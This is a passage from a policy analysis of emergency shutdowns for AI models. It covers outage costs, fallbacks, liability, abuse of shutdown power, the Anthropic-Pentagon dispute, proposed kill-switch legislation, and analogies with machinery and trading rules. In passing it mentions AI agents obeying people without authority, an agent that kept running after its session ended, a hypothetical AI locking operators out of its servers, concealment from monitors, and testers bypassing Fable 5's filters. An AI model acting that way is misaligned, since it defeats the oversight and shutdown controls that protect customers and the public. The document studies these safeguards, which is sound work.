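| Developer only, for the whole model | €12.125 million | €1.25 billion |
| Developer only, for a single account | €126,200 | €1.25 billion if it suspends them all |
| Both | €15,000 | €590 million |

In the first case, suspending only the affected firm's account lets the other 9,999 customers keep working. The firm loses 125,000 euros before the suspension and 1,200 euros from the interruption. The total of 126,200 euros is about 1% of the cost of a model-wide stop, but roughly eight times what the firm would lose if it halted its own system within fifteen minutes. If the firm has no working stop, the suspension prevents a day's loss of 1.44 million euros.

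A model-wide stop is worth its cost even if the fault affects only ten firms without their own stop. Each of them saves 1.315 million euros if the developer acts after 125 minutes instead of letting the fault run all day, so together they save more than the 12 million the outage costs. But if the developer knows which ten firms they are, it can suspend just their accounts, which costs 12,000 euros in lost work. The case for stopping everyone is strongest when the developer can't tell who is affected, or when suspending accounts one by one would take too long. Anthropic faced a version of the first problem in June, when it couldn't separate the users the government had barred from the rest.

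The 125 minutes assumed for the developer may be optimistic, since 278 minutes passed between the June directive and the end of Willison's access. At that speed, the loss with both kinds of stop would be about 1.2 billion euros instead of 590 million. The outage cost is an average, and the losses behind it may be very uneven. If ten of the 10,000 customers were hospitals that would each lose a million euros, not counting any harm to patients, they would account for 10 million of the 12 million, and the others would lose only about 200 euros each. Giving those ten hospitals a fallback would then cut the cost of a model-wide stop by more than 80%.

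The cost also depends on how long the outage lasts. If each day costs a customer 1,200 euros and the model stays off for nineteen days, the customers lose 228 million euros in total. That is still far below the 5.26 billion euros that the developer's stop saves when every firm is affected, but it is a large loss if the alarm was false.

### Fallback models, manual work and who pays

A fallback model is the cheapest protection for most office work. The error message that Willison's script received on 12 June included an instruction to switch to Opus 4.8, which many users could have done by changing one setting. Gartner (2026) advised companies not to rely on such defaults and to choose a replacement according to the risk of each task. An older model may be good enough for sorting email, but a bank would want to test it on real invoices before using it to pay any. A second model from the same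 developer also offers no protection if the developer's whole service stops.

Gartner's *First Take* on the AI Kill Switch Act warns that an agent tied directly to one developer's model stops as soon as that model does. It recommends putting a layer of software between the two, so that a company can substitute another developer's model or an open-weight model on its own servers. Since switching models can also defeat a safety stop, a bank could let its email assistant switch automatically but require an engineer to approve the change for its payment agent. The fallback model's capacity is also limited. If thousands of companies choose the same fallback, they may all call it in the same minute and be throttled by its developer.

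A company that switches to a backup model with a lower price per token may still pay more per task. According to *Quantitative Analysis*, GLM-5.2 used about 42,000 tokens on a task where GPT-5.5 used 16,000, so GLM-5.2 would be cheaper for that task only if its price per token were less than about 38% of GPT-5.5's.

Keeping staff ready to do the work by hand is more expensive. Two clerks would process fewer invoices in a day than the bank's agent does in an hour. They also need regular practice, such as paying a batch by hand each month, which reduces the savings that led the bank to deploy the agent.

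Gartner tells companies to budget for minimum backups themselves. Gartner sells advice on this kind of planning, but its reasoning is sound. The deployer decides how much of its work depends on one model and knows which parts are urgent, so it can choose a fallback more cheaply than the developer could for 10,000 companies it doesn't know. In the worked example, a firm that can halt its own system loses 110,000 euros less in a shared fault than one that waits for the developer. If the firm expects such a fault once in ten years, being able to halt the system is worth about 11,000 euros a year to it, and considerably more if it doubts that the developer will act.

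The developer should pay to build and test its own stop, including the ability to suspend one account and keep an earlier version ready. Nikki Bhargava of Reed Smith told TechTarget that adding such a feature would be "costly and burdensome", especially for existing technology that lacks it. Developers would presumably recover some of the cost through higher prices, which is reasonable because every customer benefits when a fault in someone else's account no longer shuts down the model for everyone.

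Compensation for the outage itself is more difficult. A developer that must repay its customers' outage losses in full, but bears only a tenth of the harm a fault does, has a strong reason to wait. If the outage losses were 12 million euros, it would wait until it expected the fault to do 120 million in harm, even though stopping would be better overall once that harm exceeded 12 million. If it owed nothing for outages, it might stop too readily. One way to correct both errors is to make the developer bear the same share of each loss. If it were liable for a tenth of each, it would stop when stopping was best overall, leaving aside its own lost revenue. Contracts could approximate this with service credits that rise with the length of an outage, and with liability for the same share of the harm from faults the developer fails to stop.

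The AI Kill Switch Act provides no compensation to the developer or its customers when the government orders a stop. Compensating a developer for withdrawing a dangerous model would reward it for releasing the model. A customer that did nothing wrong has a stronger claim, but a promise to cover its losses would also reduce its reason to keep a fallback. For hospitals and waterworks, the money would do more good before an emergency, because later compensation would come too late for patients who had been turned away. Regulators could require these organisations to keep a tested way of working without the model, and let them fund it through the budgets and charges that already pay for backup generators.

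## Whether a built-in shutdown power can be abused

A mechanism that can halt a model for 10,000 companies can harm all of them if someone uses it without good reason. An attacker might break into it, a developer might use it to win a dispute with a customer, or a government might order a halt to punish a company it dislikes. Each danger needs its own protection, and a law that requires the mechanism increases some of these dangers more than others.

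### A target for attackers

The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), a July opinion article against the AI Kill Switch Act, describes a hypothetical AI system that has disabled air traffic control and changed the passwords on its own servers, locking out the people trying to stop it. The article argues that a kill switch would not prevent this and would create "new risks and dangers" for critical infrastructure. It recommends rigorous testing, secure design and resilience instead. CyberScoop develops the security argument further, calling a kill switch a backdoor, a deliberate weakness that attackers will look for and defenders have to guard. It warns that a law requiring one would advertise its existence.

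CyberScoop's main example is the Clipper Chip, which the US National Security Agency developed in 1993 to encrypt calls and data while guaranteeing the government access. The next year, Matt Blaze, then at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found a serious flaw. Users could forge the data field on which the government's access depended, and so keep the encryption while shutting the government out. CyberScoop concedes that the comparison is loose, because the chip endangered the secrecy of messages, while a kill switch endangers the availability of a service. Blaze's finding also shows that the required mechanism was easy for users to evade, which is a separate worry from an outsider seizing it.

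The argument that a built-in shutdown power creates a backdoor is weak for a model on its developer's own servers. The developer can already refuse every request, so an intruder who took over the right administrator's account could do the same today. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that AI companies are already building emergency brakes. The bill also wouldn't give the government its own switch. The Department of Homeland Security would send an order and the company's staff would carry it out, so someone who broke into the department's computers could forge an order but couldn't halt a model directly.

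A legal duty could still add some risk. A company that now needs several teams to take down a model might replace their work with a single command to satisfy a regulator, and an intruder could then take the model down faster too. The argument that a duty adds risk is much stronger where no remote stop exists. For example, a developer can't send commands to a copy of its model on a bank's isolated server. If the law required developers to be able to stop such copies, someone would have to open a connection, which an attacker might use to stop or alter the model.

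The bill sets no security requirements for the shutdown mechanism, such as limits on who can use it or a record of each use, though the department could add them in its rules. Axios notes that researchers don't yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them. In the Examiner's scenario, the shutdown fails because the AI system controls the machines that hold the mechanism. The developer therefore has to keep the mechanism in accounts that neither the model nor any agent can access.

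### Checking who gave the order

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira et al., 2026) describes AI agents that obeyed people with no authority over them, which shows why a stop command needs proof of who sent it. An email that appears to come from the Department of Homeland Security can be forged, so the developer could require a digital signature that only the department can produce, then call a number it already has on file to confirm the order.

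Requiring two people to approve a shutdown makes a forged order less likely to succeed but can delay a genuine one. Suppose five people at the developer can halt the model. A forged order has a 1% chance of fooling each of them, and each has a 90% chance of answering the phone within ten minutes. If any one can act alone, a fraudster who tries all five succeeds about 4.9% of the time. If two must agree, the fraudster's chance falls to about 0.1%, and the chance of reaching at least two people within ten minutes is still above 99.9%. The calculation assumes that the five judge the order independently and that no single failure cuts off all their phones.

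Narrow stops can have lighter checks. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026), in *AI Kill Switches*, a guide from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, note that a broader stop may do more collateral damage. A developer could let one engineer suspend an account but require two to halt the whole model. It should check restart commands as carefully as stop commands, because a fraudster could use one to put a faulty model back into service.

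A deployer's shutdown power can also be abused, but the damage would be smaller. In the invented example of a model with 10,000 customers, a false stop costs 1,200 euros if it affects one firm and 12 million if it affects all of them. But a small deployer may be easier to deceive. A dental practice might give its booking agent's password to anyone who calls and claims to be the vendor. An attacker would have to deceive such practices one at a time, unless they all rented their agents from the same vendor. In that case, the attacker could target the vendor's controls instead.

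### Whether Anthropic could switch off the Pentagon's model

A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon has tested the fear that a developer might use its controls against a customer. The Pentagon had used Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's model for national security work, through partner companies since March 2025. It wanted access for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. When talks failed in February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes. The *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California quotes one statute's definition, which covers the risk that an adversary may sabotage or subvert a national security system to disrupt it.

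Anthropic replied that it could not disrupt the Pentagon's systems. In a March filing, its head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy, said the company "does not have the access required to disable the technology" or to change the model's behaviour before or during operations, according to AI News' *Anthropic Denies It Could Sabotage AI Tools During War* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reports that in April the company told an appeals court that it had no visibility into the deployed technology and no kill switch for it, and that the Pentagon could test models before deploying them.

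These statements come from a company defending itself, and they concern only models that the military has deployed, not those that ordinary customers use. According to the injunction order, the public version of Claude has safeguards that can detect and stop activity in real time. In June, Anthropic cut off every user of Fable 5 within hours.

The government's lawyers later stressed what Anthropic might do to a model before delivering it. At a hearing on 30 July, reported live by Parloff (2026) in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, James Harlow of the Justice Department argued that each update gave Anthropic a chance to add an undisclosed restriction, and that the Pentagon can't inspect a model the way it can take apart a rifle. Anthropic's lawyer, Michael Mongan, replied that the government had turned to this argument only after the company made clear that it had no control after deployment.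 He added that a saboteur would have promised anything to get the contract instead of objecting openly to its terms.

The courts ruled differently on the two designations. Judge Rita Lin permanently blocked one on 27 August. She found that it was unlawful retaliation and violated due process, but left the Pentagon free to choose another vendor, MeriTalk reports. She called the government's record "slim" in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority held that the Pentagon had sufficient grounds to consider continued use of Claude a national security risk, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). CCIA, a technology trade association, objected in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision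 Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position.

The filings don't show that Anthropic could halt the Pentagon's copies. If Ramasamy's account is right, a developer can deliver a model without keeping the ability to stop it remotely, though the customer still depends on the developer for honest updates. The Washington Examiner's *Silicon Valley can't own the Pentagon's kill switch*, another opinion article, argues that the government should keep the authority and the technical means to stop such a system, freeze an approved version or return to an earlier one. Freezing a version would give the Pentagon time to test each update, but it would delay the developer's repairs.

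The AI Kill Switch Act has no exemption for military systems, and it is unclear whether the developer's duty to stop inference extends to copies that a customer controls. If it does, Anthropic might have to build the remote stop that it told the courts it didn't have.

### When a developer cuts off a company

Most companies have less protection than the Pentagon because the developer runs the model for them. Suppose the bank disputes a bill and the developer suspends the bank's payment agent on the last day of the month, when suppliers are waiting for their money. The bank may give in even if it is right about the bill.

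The developer can shut down its system with or without a shutdown law, but a law might give it an excuse to abuse that power. The duty to suspend accounts in the AI Kill Switch Act, as introduced in the U.S. Congress, covers accounts that might breach the developer's own terms of service. The bill doesn't entitle the customer to an explanation or an appeal.

A contract could guard against abuse of the shutdown power without delaying an emergency stop. The developer could suspend a bank's account immediately on safety grounds, but it would have to show the bank its evidence within a day. If the developer had invented the danger, an outside arbitrator could order it to restore access and pay compensation.

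### Dependence on American suppliers

Customers outside the United States also have to consider what the developer's government might do. CEPA, a think tank on US-European relations, notes that the June directive against Anthropic came without warning or a transition period and angered Europeans. CyberScoop argues that a required kill switch would make foreign governments reluctant to use American AI agents and reinforce European fears of a shutdown from Washington. The Logic's *U.S. Congress members propose an AI kill switch* reports that the Trump administration has tried to play down talk abroad that it holds such a switch.

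Rejecting the bill would not remove this risk, because the government acted in June without a kill-switch law. A European bank would protect itself better with a fallback that no American company hosts, such as an open-weight model on its own servers. The bank would then need its own way to stop that model.

### Whether the June directive was lawful

In a secret letter in June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that the company now needed an export licence. Bloomberg published the letter four days later. The department can impose this requirement on one company without first inviting public comment. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026), a law professor at the University of Minnesota, finds the legal framework plausible on its face. Under the export rules, giving a foreign national controlled technology can count as exporting it to that person's home country, even if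 the technology never leaves the United States. Rozenshtein also writes that the government had never before enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

It is legally difficult to treat access to Fable 5 as an export because customers never receive the model. They send prompts and get answers, while the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers it a stretch to call this a release of the model's technology. The Commerce Department has treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules, and in 2016 it explained that potential access to technology is not a release. Rozenshtein points out that the House passed a bill in January to extend the controls to remote access, which would hardly have been necessary if the existing rules clearly covered it.

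The department could reply that a foreign laboratory can copy much of a model's ability through distillation, which means asking the model a vast number of questions and training another model on the answers. But the Harvard essay notes that the rule on releases to foreign nationals excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Rozenshtein suggests that some answers, such as information needed for a cyberattack, might themselves count as controlled technology. The letter, however, restricted the models as a whole and identified no such answers.

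The letter's scope was also hard to square with the rules it cited. One of those rules concerns military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, but the letter covered foreign nationals from every country. A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the directive in court on 23 June, a week before the government lifted the controls.

Rozenshtein also criticises the directive as "a standardless export letter based on contested technical facts and personality conflicts." The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber abilities, and Hegseth publicly celebrated the action against Anthropic, which was already suing the Pentagon. This doesn't prove that the government meant to punish Anthropic, but without a published standard, outsiders couldn't easily tell a security decision from retaliation. Rozenshtein wants Congress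 to set meaningful standards and a defined process.

The government can also get a developer to comply without issuing an order. Perez says that OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, under protest, although the arrangement rested on voluntary agreements. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, counts such closed-door pressure among the blunt tools the government uses because it lacks a trusted process. A kill-switch law with good safeguards would not prevent this kind of pressure.

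### Orders under the AI Kill Switch Act

Lieu, the bill's sponsor, treats the June episode as an argument for it. The government had to improvise with a trade measure, he writes, and "Emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure." His bill would require the Department of Homeland Security to determine that a "covered incident" had occurred before it ordered a halt, and to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. The bill defines four kinds of incident:

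- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut down;
- unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the system from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a loss of control.

The way testers found to get around Fable 5's filters probably fits none of these, so the department could not have used the bill to order the June withdrawal. But the bill leaves export controls in place, and the government could still use those instead when they gave it more freedom than the bill did.

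Klaassen and Frazier (2026) argue in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that lawmakers' plans leave it "dangerously unclear" who triggers a kill switch, what it shuts off and when its use is justified. Lieu's bill names the department that can give an order. It is less clear about when an order is justified, because it defines loss of control to include a system acting against its operator's instructions in any "high-stakes context" and sets no minimum level of harm. A payment agent that ignored a bank's instructions might qualify. What gets shut off depends on a general requirement that the action be proportionate to the incident.

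A company could petition the department to reconsider an order but would have to obey it in the meantime. If the order arrived at noon on a Monday, the company would have until noon on Wednesday to file the petition. The department would then have five days to respond, and silence would count as a refusal. A week could therefore pass without a decision from anyone outside the department that gave the order. A company that defied the order for that week could be fined up to $140 million, at the maximum of $20 million a day.

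The company could also ask the D.C. Circuit to review the order if it filed within 60 days. The bill sets no deadline for the court to rule. The same court took 200 days to rule on Anthropic's challenge to the Pentagon, which it received on 9 March. Gulf News' *Anthropic seeks to debunk Pentagon's claims about its control over AI technology* reports that in April the court refused to block the Pentagon's actions while it considered the case. The judges might act faster if an order had shut down a widely used model. If they didn't, rivals could overtake the model before the court ruled, and the developer could lose its customers even if it won the case.

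Customers would have fewer rights than the developer because only the company that received the order could use the bill's appeal process. This matters most if the department abuses its power to have a single account or user suspended. After a covered incident, for example, officials might order a newspaper's account suspended on a weak pretext. The newspaper would have to persuade the developer to object or find grounds to sue under other laws. The department would also have to report each order to Congress, but the bill doesn't set a deadline for the report or require anyone to publish it.

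### A court before or after the stop

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft would let the government block a model only if it first showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this test, which would have made the June withdrawal harder to order.

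| | June directive | AI Kill Switch Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides first | Commerce Department | Department of Homeland Security | A court |
| What the government must establish | That the export rules apply | That a covered incident has occurred | That a catastrophic risk is imminent |
| The model while the company objects | Restricted | Subject to the order | Available until the court rules |

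The two bills would also cover different emergencies. If the agents at two hundred banks each made twelve extra payments a minute, averaging $2,000, the total would reach $100 million in about 21 minutes. The department could order a halt under the AI Kill Switch Act if it counted that money as economic damage, but a judge might not regard double payments as a catastrophe. Conversely, if a model could help someone build a biological weapon, the government might be able to show an imminent catastrophic risk before any covered incident had occurred.

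Waiting for a judge can be expensive. In the invented example in which a fault affects all 10,000 customers, the 4,000 firms without a working stop together lose 4 million euros a minute, or 240 million in an hour. A baseless stop that cost all the customers 12 million a day would take twenty days to cause the same loss. But the example assumes a severe fault and a developer that refuses to act on its own. If the government can't point to any harm under way, as in June, waiting a day for a court ruling may cost very little.

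A law could combine the two approaches by letting an order take effect immediately but end after three days unless a court found the evidence sufficient. In the example, a baseless order would then cost customers 36 million euros, compared with 84 million for a week under the AI Kill Switch Act. Officials could still misuse the three days, for instance to spoil a product launch. The law would also have to stop them from renewing an order on the same evidence.

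## Whether a divided duty works: machinery and electronic trading

Lawmakers divided the duty to provide an emergency stop long before they turned to AI. In European factories, the machine's manufacturer must install the stop, and the employer must keep the machine safe to use. In European share trading, a firm and the exchange it trades on must each be able to cancel the firm's orders immediately. Both industries have divided the duty at scale, and one American trading failure nearly refutes the argument that a company will stop its own system because its money is at risk.

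### The manufacturer's button and the employer's upkeep

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, replaces a 2006 directive and applies from January 2027. Manufacturers must fit machines with at least one emergency stop, except on hand-held tools and on machines where a stop wouldn't lessen the risk. The stop must halt the hazardous process "as quickly as possible, without creating additional risks." If several machines work together, the stop must also be able to halt any linked equipment that would be dangerous to leave running. It is a backup to guards and other protection and can't replace them.

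The regulation sets precise rules for restarting a machine, which AI laws mostly ignore. A stop command lasts until someone deliberately releases the stop device, and releasing it only permits a restart. Someone must then start the machine separately, unless it runs automatically and can restart without danger. The bank's payment agent would not meet this standard if it resumed within seconds of the developer lifting a block. A machine must also stay safe if it loses its network connection, so a manufacturer that uses a remote AI model to control one has to plan for the model to stop responding.

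The European Union's *Directive 2009/104/EC* (2009) covers the employer that uses the machine. The employer must choose equipment that suits the workplace, maintain it throughout its working life and train the people who use it. If a machine's safety depends on how it is installed, a competent person must inspect it before its first use. Machines that can deteriorate dangerously need regular inspections and a special inspection after an accident or a modification. The employer must keep the inspection results for the authorities.

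Both sets of duties cover the stop control. The directive requires all work equipment to have a control that stops it completely and safely, with an emergency stop where the hazard makes one necessary. Employers had four years to bring machines already in use at the end of 1992 up to this standard. A factory with an old press that lacked a stop had to add one, even if the manufacturer had gone out of business. The EU AI Act is more lenient, since it exempts many high-risk systems already in use until their design changes significantly.

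This division works because the machine is in one place and the danger is visible. If a packing machine catches a worker's sleeve, a colleague sees it, reaches the button and stops everything nearby that could hurt someone. Nobody has to call the manufacturer, which has already done its part by supplying a working button. The packing machine has what Perez calls a simple stop, like an escalator's. Perez's other three types are sequenced, as in a process plant; networked, as on a railway; and distributed, as with AI agents.

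The machinery rule requires a manufacturer to give its customer the means to stop the machine. Applied to AI, it would require a developer to give each bank a command that blocked the bank's own calls to the model until the bank released it. Such a command would have helped the AWS customer whose agent kept calling the model after its session had officially ended. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act instead requires a company to be able to stop the technology itself.

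Stop buttons at each site work poorly, however, when every site has the same fault. Two hundred factories may own the same defective machine, but the defect will often injure someone at one of them first, which gives the manufacturer time to warn the rest. A faulty model update can reach two hundred banks on the same evening. Inspection is also harder for models, because a developer can replace one overnight without the bank doing anything, whereas a machine that passed in March will be much the same in April unless it has worn or someone has altered it.

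### Two ways to cancel the same order

Trading is closer to the bank's problem because programs act faster than people can follow, and one firm's error can change prices for everyone. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires a firm that trades by algorithm to have "kill functionality", meaning it can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders (offers to buy or sell that nobody has yet taken up) on every exchange it uses. ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, was asked whether this meant a single button for all orders. Its *Kill functionality* (2017) describes the duty as the ability to pull any or all of them at once.

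The firm must know which algorithm, trader or client is behind each order, so that it can cancel some orders without cancelling all of them. If it buys its software from someone else, it remains fully responsible and must know enough about the software to meet its duties. It also needs a counter that disables a trading system after a set number of repeated executions. Unlike the bank's hourly payment limit, which resets by itself, the trading system stays off until a designated employee turns it back on.

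The exchange has a second stop. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), it must monitor orders in real time, both for each member firm and in total, with alerts within five seconds. It can suspend a member on its own initiative, and it must be able to cancel a member's unexecuted orders in three situations:

- the member asks, because a technical problem prevents it from deleting them;
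- the order book contains erroneous duplicate orders;
- the exchange or the regulator has suspended the member.

In the first situation, the exchange acts for a firm whose own stop has failed. In the second, it can act without waiting for the firm to notice the problem. Exchanges must also publish their policies on suspensions and cancellations, so members know beforehand when to expect them.

Some traders reach an exchange through another firm's connection. The firm that provides the connection remains responsible for how its clients use it. The European Commission therefore requires the firm to pass every client order through its own controls, which clients can't change, and to be able to stop all of a client's orders.

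The American rule focuses on this middle layer. The Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), known as the market access rule, requires the broker that provides access to reject orders that exceed its financial limits or appear to be duplicates. These controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control." A broker can assign some regulatory checks by contract to a customer that is also a registered broker and knows the final client better, but it can't assign the financial limits. It remains responsible for all the controls, including any it assigns, and its chief executive must certify each year that they comply. The rule is meant to keep bad orders out of the market and doesn't expressly require a way to cancel those already there.

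### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, had been subject to the American rule for about a year when its trading system failed on 1 August 2012. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US securities regulator that Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings, describes that morning's events in detail.

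Knight had written new code for its order router, the program that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. The code reused a setting that had once activated an old function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but had left it on its servers, and in 2005 it had moved the code that signaled to Power Peg when an order was complete. In July 2012 a technician mistakenly copied the new code to only seven of the router's eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

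From about 8 a.m. on 1 August, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error with Power Peg. The emails weren't designed as alerts, and nobody acted on them. When the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server began filling customers' orders over and over, because another part of Knight's system recorded that the orders were complete but didn't send that information to the router. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced more than 4 million trades. Knight was left with unwanted positions worth about $6.65 billion and lost over $460 million.

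Senior staff saw the positions building up at the opening. But the monitoring screen didn't show the limits or sound an alarm, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. The account collecting the unwanted shares had a limit of $2 million. At the average rate that morning, the positions would have passed that limit in about a second, but Knight hadn't connected it to anything that could block an order. Knight also had no procedure for halting the router if it malfunctioned, and no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

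The engineers therefore looked for the cause while the system kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, but those servers still held Power Peg, so the fault spread to them. Returning to an earlier version, as the engineers did, is one of the gentler measures available to an AI developer, but here it made things worse because nobody had tested what that version would do.

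Knight is evidence against the view that deployers will protect themselves. It bore the loss directly and employed specialists, yet had no way to stop quickly. The legal duty hadn't helped much either. Knight's compliance staff had reviewed its controls and concluded that they satisfied the rule, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In its first enforcement action under the rule, the SEC (2013) announced a $12 million settlement, which was small compared with the trading loss.

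The later European rules could have limited Knight's losses but not prevented them entirely. Cancelling unexecuted orders would have done little about the millions that had already become trades, but the exchanges could also have suspended Knight. Knight averaged about 1,500 trades a second, so at that rate a five-second alert would have come after some 7,400 trades and a loss of around $850,000. Any further loss would have depended on how fast someone acted on the alert. A limit that blocked orders automatically would have been better than cancelling orders or suspending the firm.

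### What examiners have found since

There is little evidence on how the layers have performed since Knight, and most of it concerns compliance, not accidents. It comes from FINRA, which supervises American brokers. FINRA's *Market Access*, which covers its 2021 findings, describes firms that relied on outside vendors' controls without understanding how they worked. Some had let the trading platform set the limits on their bond orders and weren't sure what those limits were. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, which covers the following year's findings, repeats the complaint about vendors and again describes platforms setting firms' limits.

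FINRA doesn't say how many firms were involved, so the problem may be rare. It is still the most instructive failure in this history because it reduces two safeguards to one. If the bank's stop works 95% of the time and the developer's works 90% of the time, independently of each other, both fail one time in 200. If the bank relies on the developer's stop alone, the failure rate is one time in ten. A law that divides the duty would need to require each company to set its own limits and show an examiner that it knows what they are.

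### How far the comparison with AI holds

An exchange has several advantages that a model developer lacks.

| | Machine manufacturer | Exchange | Model developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees the harm | No, but the worker does | Much of it, in orders and prices | Requests, but rarely their effects |
| Can isolate one customer | Each button stops one site's equipment | Yes, one member at a time | Yes on its own service; otherwise it needs the host |
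| Activity beyond its reach | The manufacturer's other machines | Orders on other exchanges | Downloaded copies and rival models |
| Tests of the stop | Employer's inspections | Required of both firms and exchanges | None required by the AI Kill Switch Act |

The exchange sees more because the harm occurs on its own system. In 37 of the stocks Knight traded, its orders made up more than half the volume while the price moved by over 10%. A developer can't see the bank's ledger, but the bank could tell it the normal payment rate, such as no more than six a minute, and ask it to block anything faster. Brokers already set such limits for each client. This limit would catch an agent that suddenly quadrupled its payments, but not one that paid the wrong supplier at the usual rate.

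The trading rules for isolating a customer are the ones AI companies could copy most directly. A European firm that provides market access must give each client a unique code. If a client passes that access on to its own clients, the firm must be able to tell their orders apart but doesn't have to know who they are. Cloud hosts could label agents the same way. A developer could then ask a host to stop an agent by its code, without learning which bank it belonged to or reading the bank's data.

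A developer doesn't have the control over models that an exchange has over its own market. An order has no effect until an exchange accepts it, so a firm can't get round a suspension by running a private copy of the exchange. But a bank whose developer shuts down its model can run a downloaded one or switch to another developer's. For payments, the closest thing to an exchange is the payment system, which every transfer must pass through whichever model requested it. A second stop there, controlled by someone other than the bank, could halt payments requested by copies that no developer can shut down. It wouldn't stop an agent from deleting files on the bank's own machines.

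The testing rules for electronic trading would transfer well to AI. Each year, European trading firms must check that their systems and controls can handle twice the highest message and trading volumes of the previous six months. They must also review and test their shutdown arrangements, and periodically check that staff can reach each other outside trading hours. Exchanges must give members a separate test environment, with knowledgeable staff, for trying out connections and the command that cancels orders when a connection drops. By comparison, few respondents to ISACA's poll said their organisation regularly tested an AI shutdown process.

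A developer could offer its customers the same kind of rehearsal through a test account that refuses calls halfway through a task. The bank would find out whether its agent halts, keeps retrying or switches to another model. Models are less predictable than most trading programs, so a successful test is weaker evidence of how the agent will behave later. But the controls that stop the agent, such as key revocation and payment limits, are ordinary software, and the bank can test them as thoroughly as a trading firm tests its own controls.

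Exchanges can also be more selective about their customers than AI developers can. They assess each member before admitting it, review members every year and can expel those that don't comply. A developer with thousands of business customers would struggle to examine every dental practice that uses a booking agent, but it could examine the customers whose agents move large sums or control equipment. It would have less reason to do so than a broker, which is responsible for its clients' trades, unless the law or a contract made the developer responsible for some of the harm those agents caused.

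Finally, an unfilled order is unusually easy to undo, because cancelling it leaves the buyer and the seller where they were. An AI agent halted halfway through a task may leave effects that are much harder to reverse. Trading firms face the same problem once their orders have been filled, so the European rules require them to plan how they will manage outstanding orders and positions after a shutdown. When Knight's router stopped, the firm still had to unwind positions worth billions of dollars.
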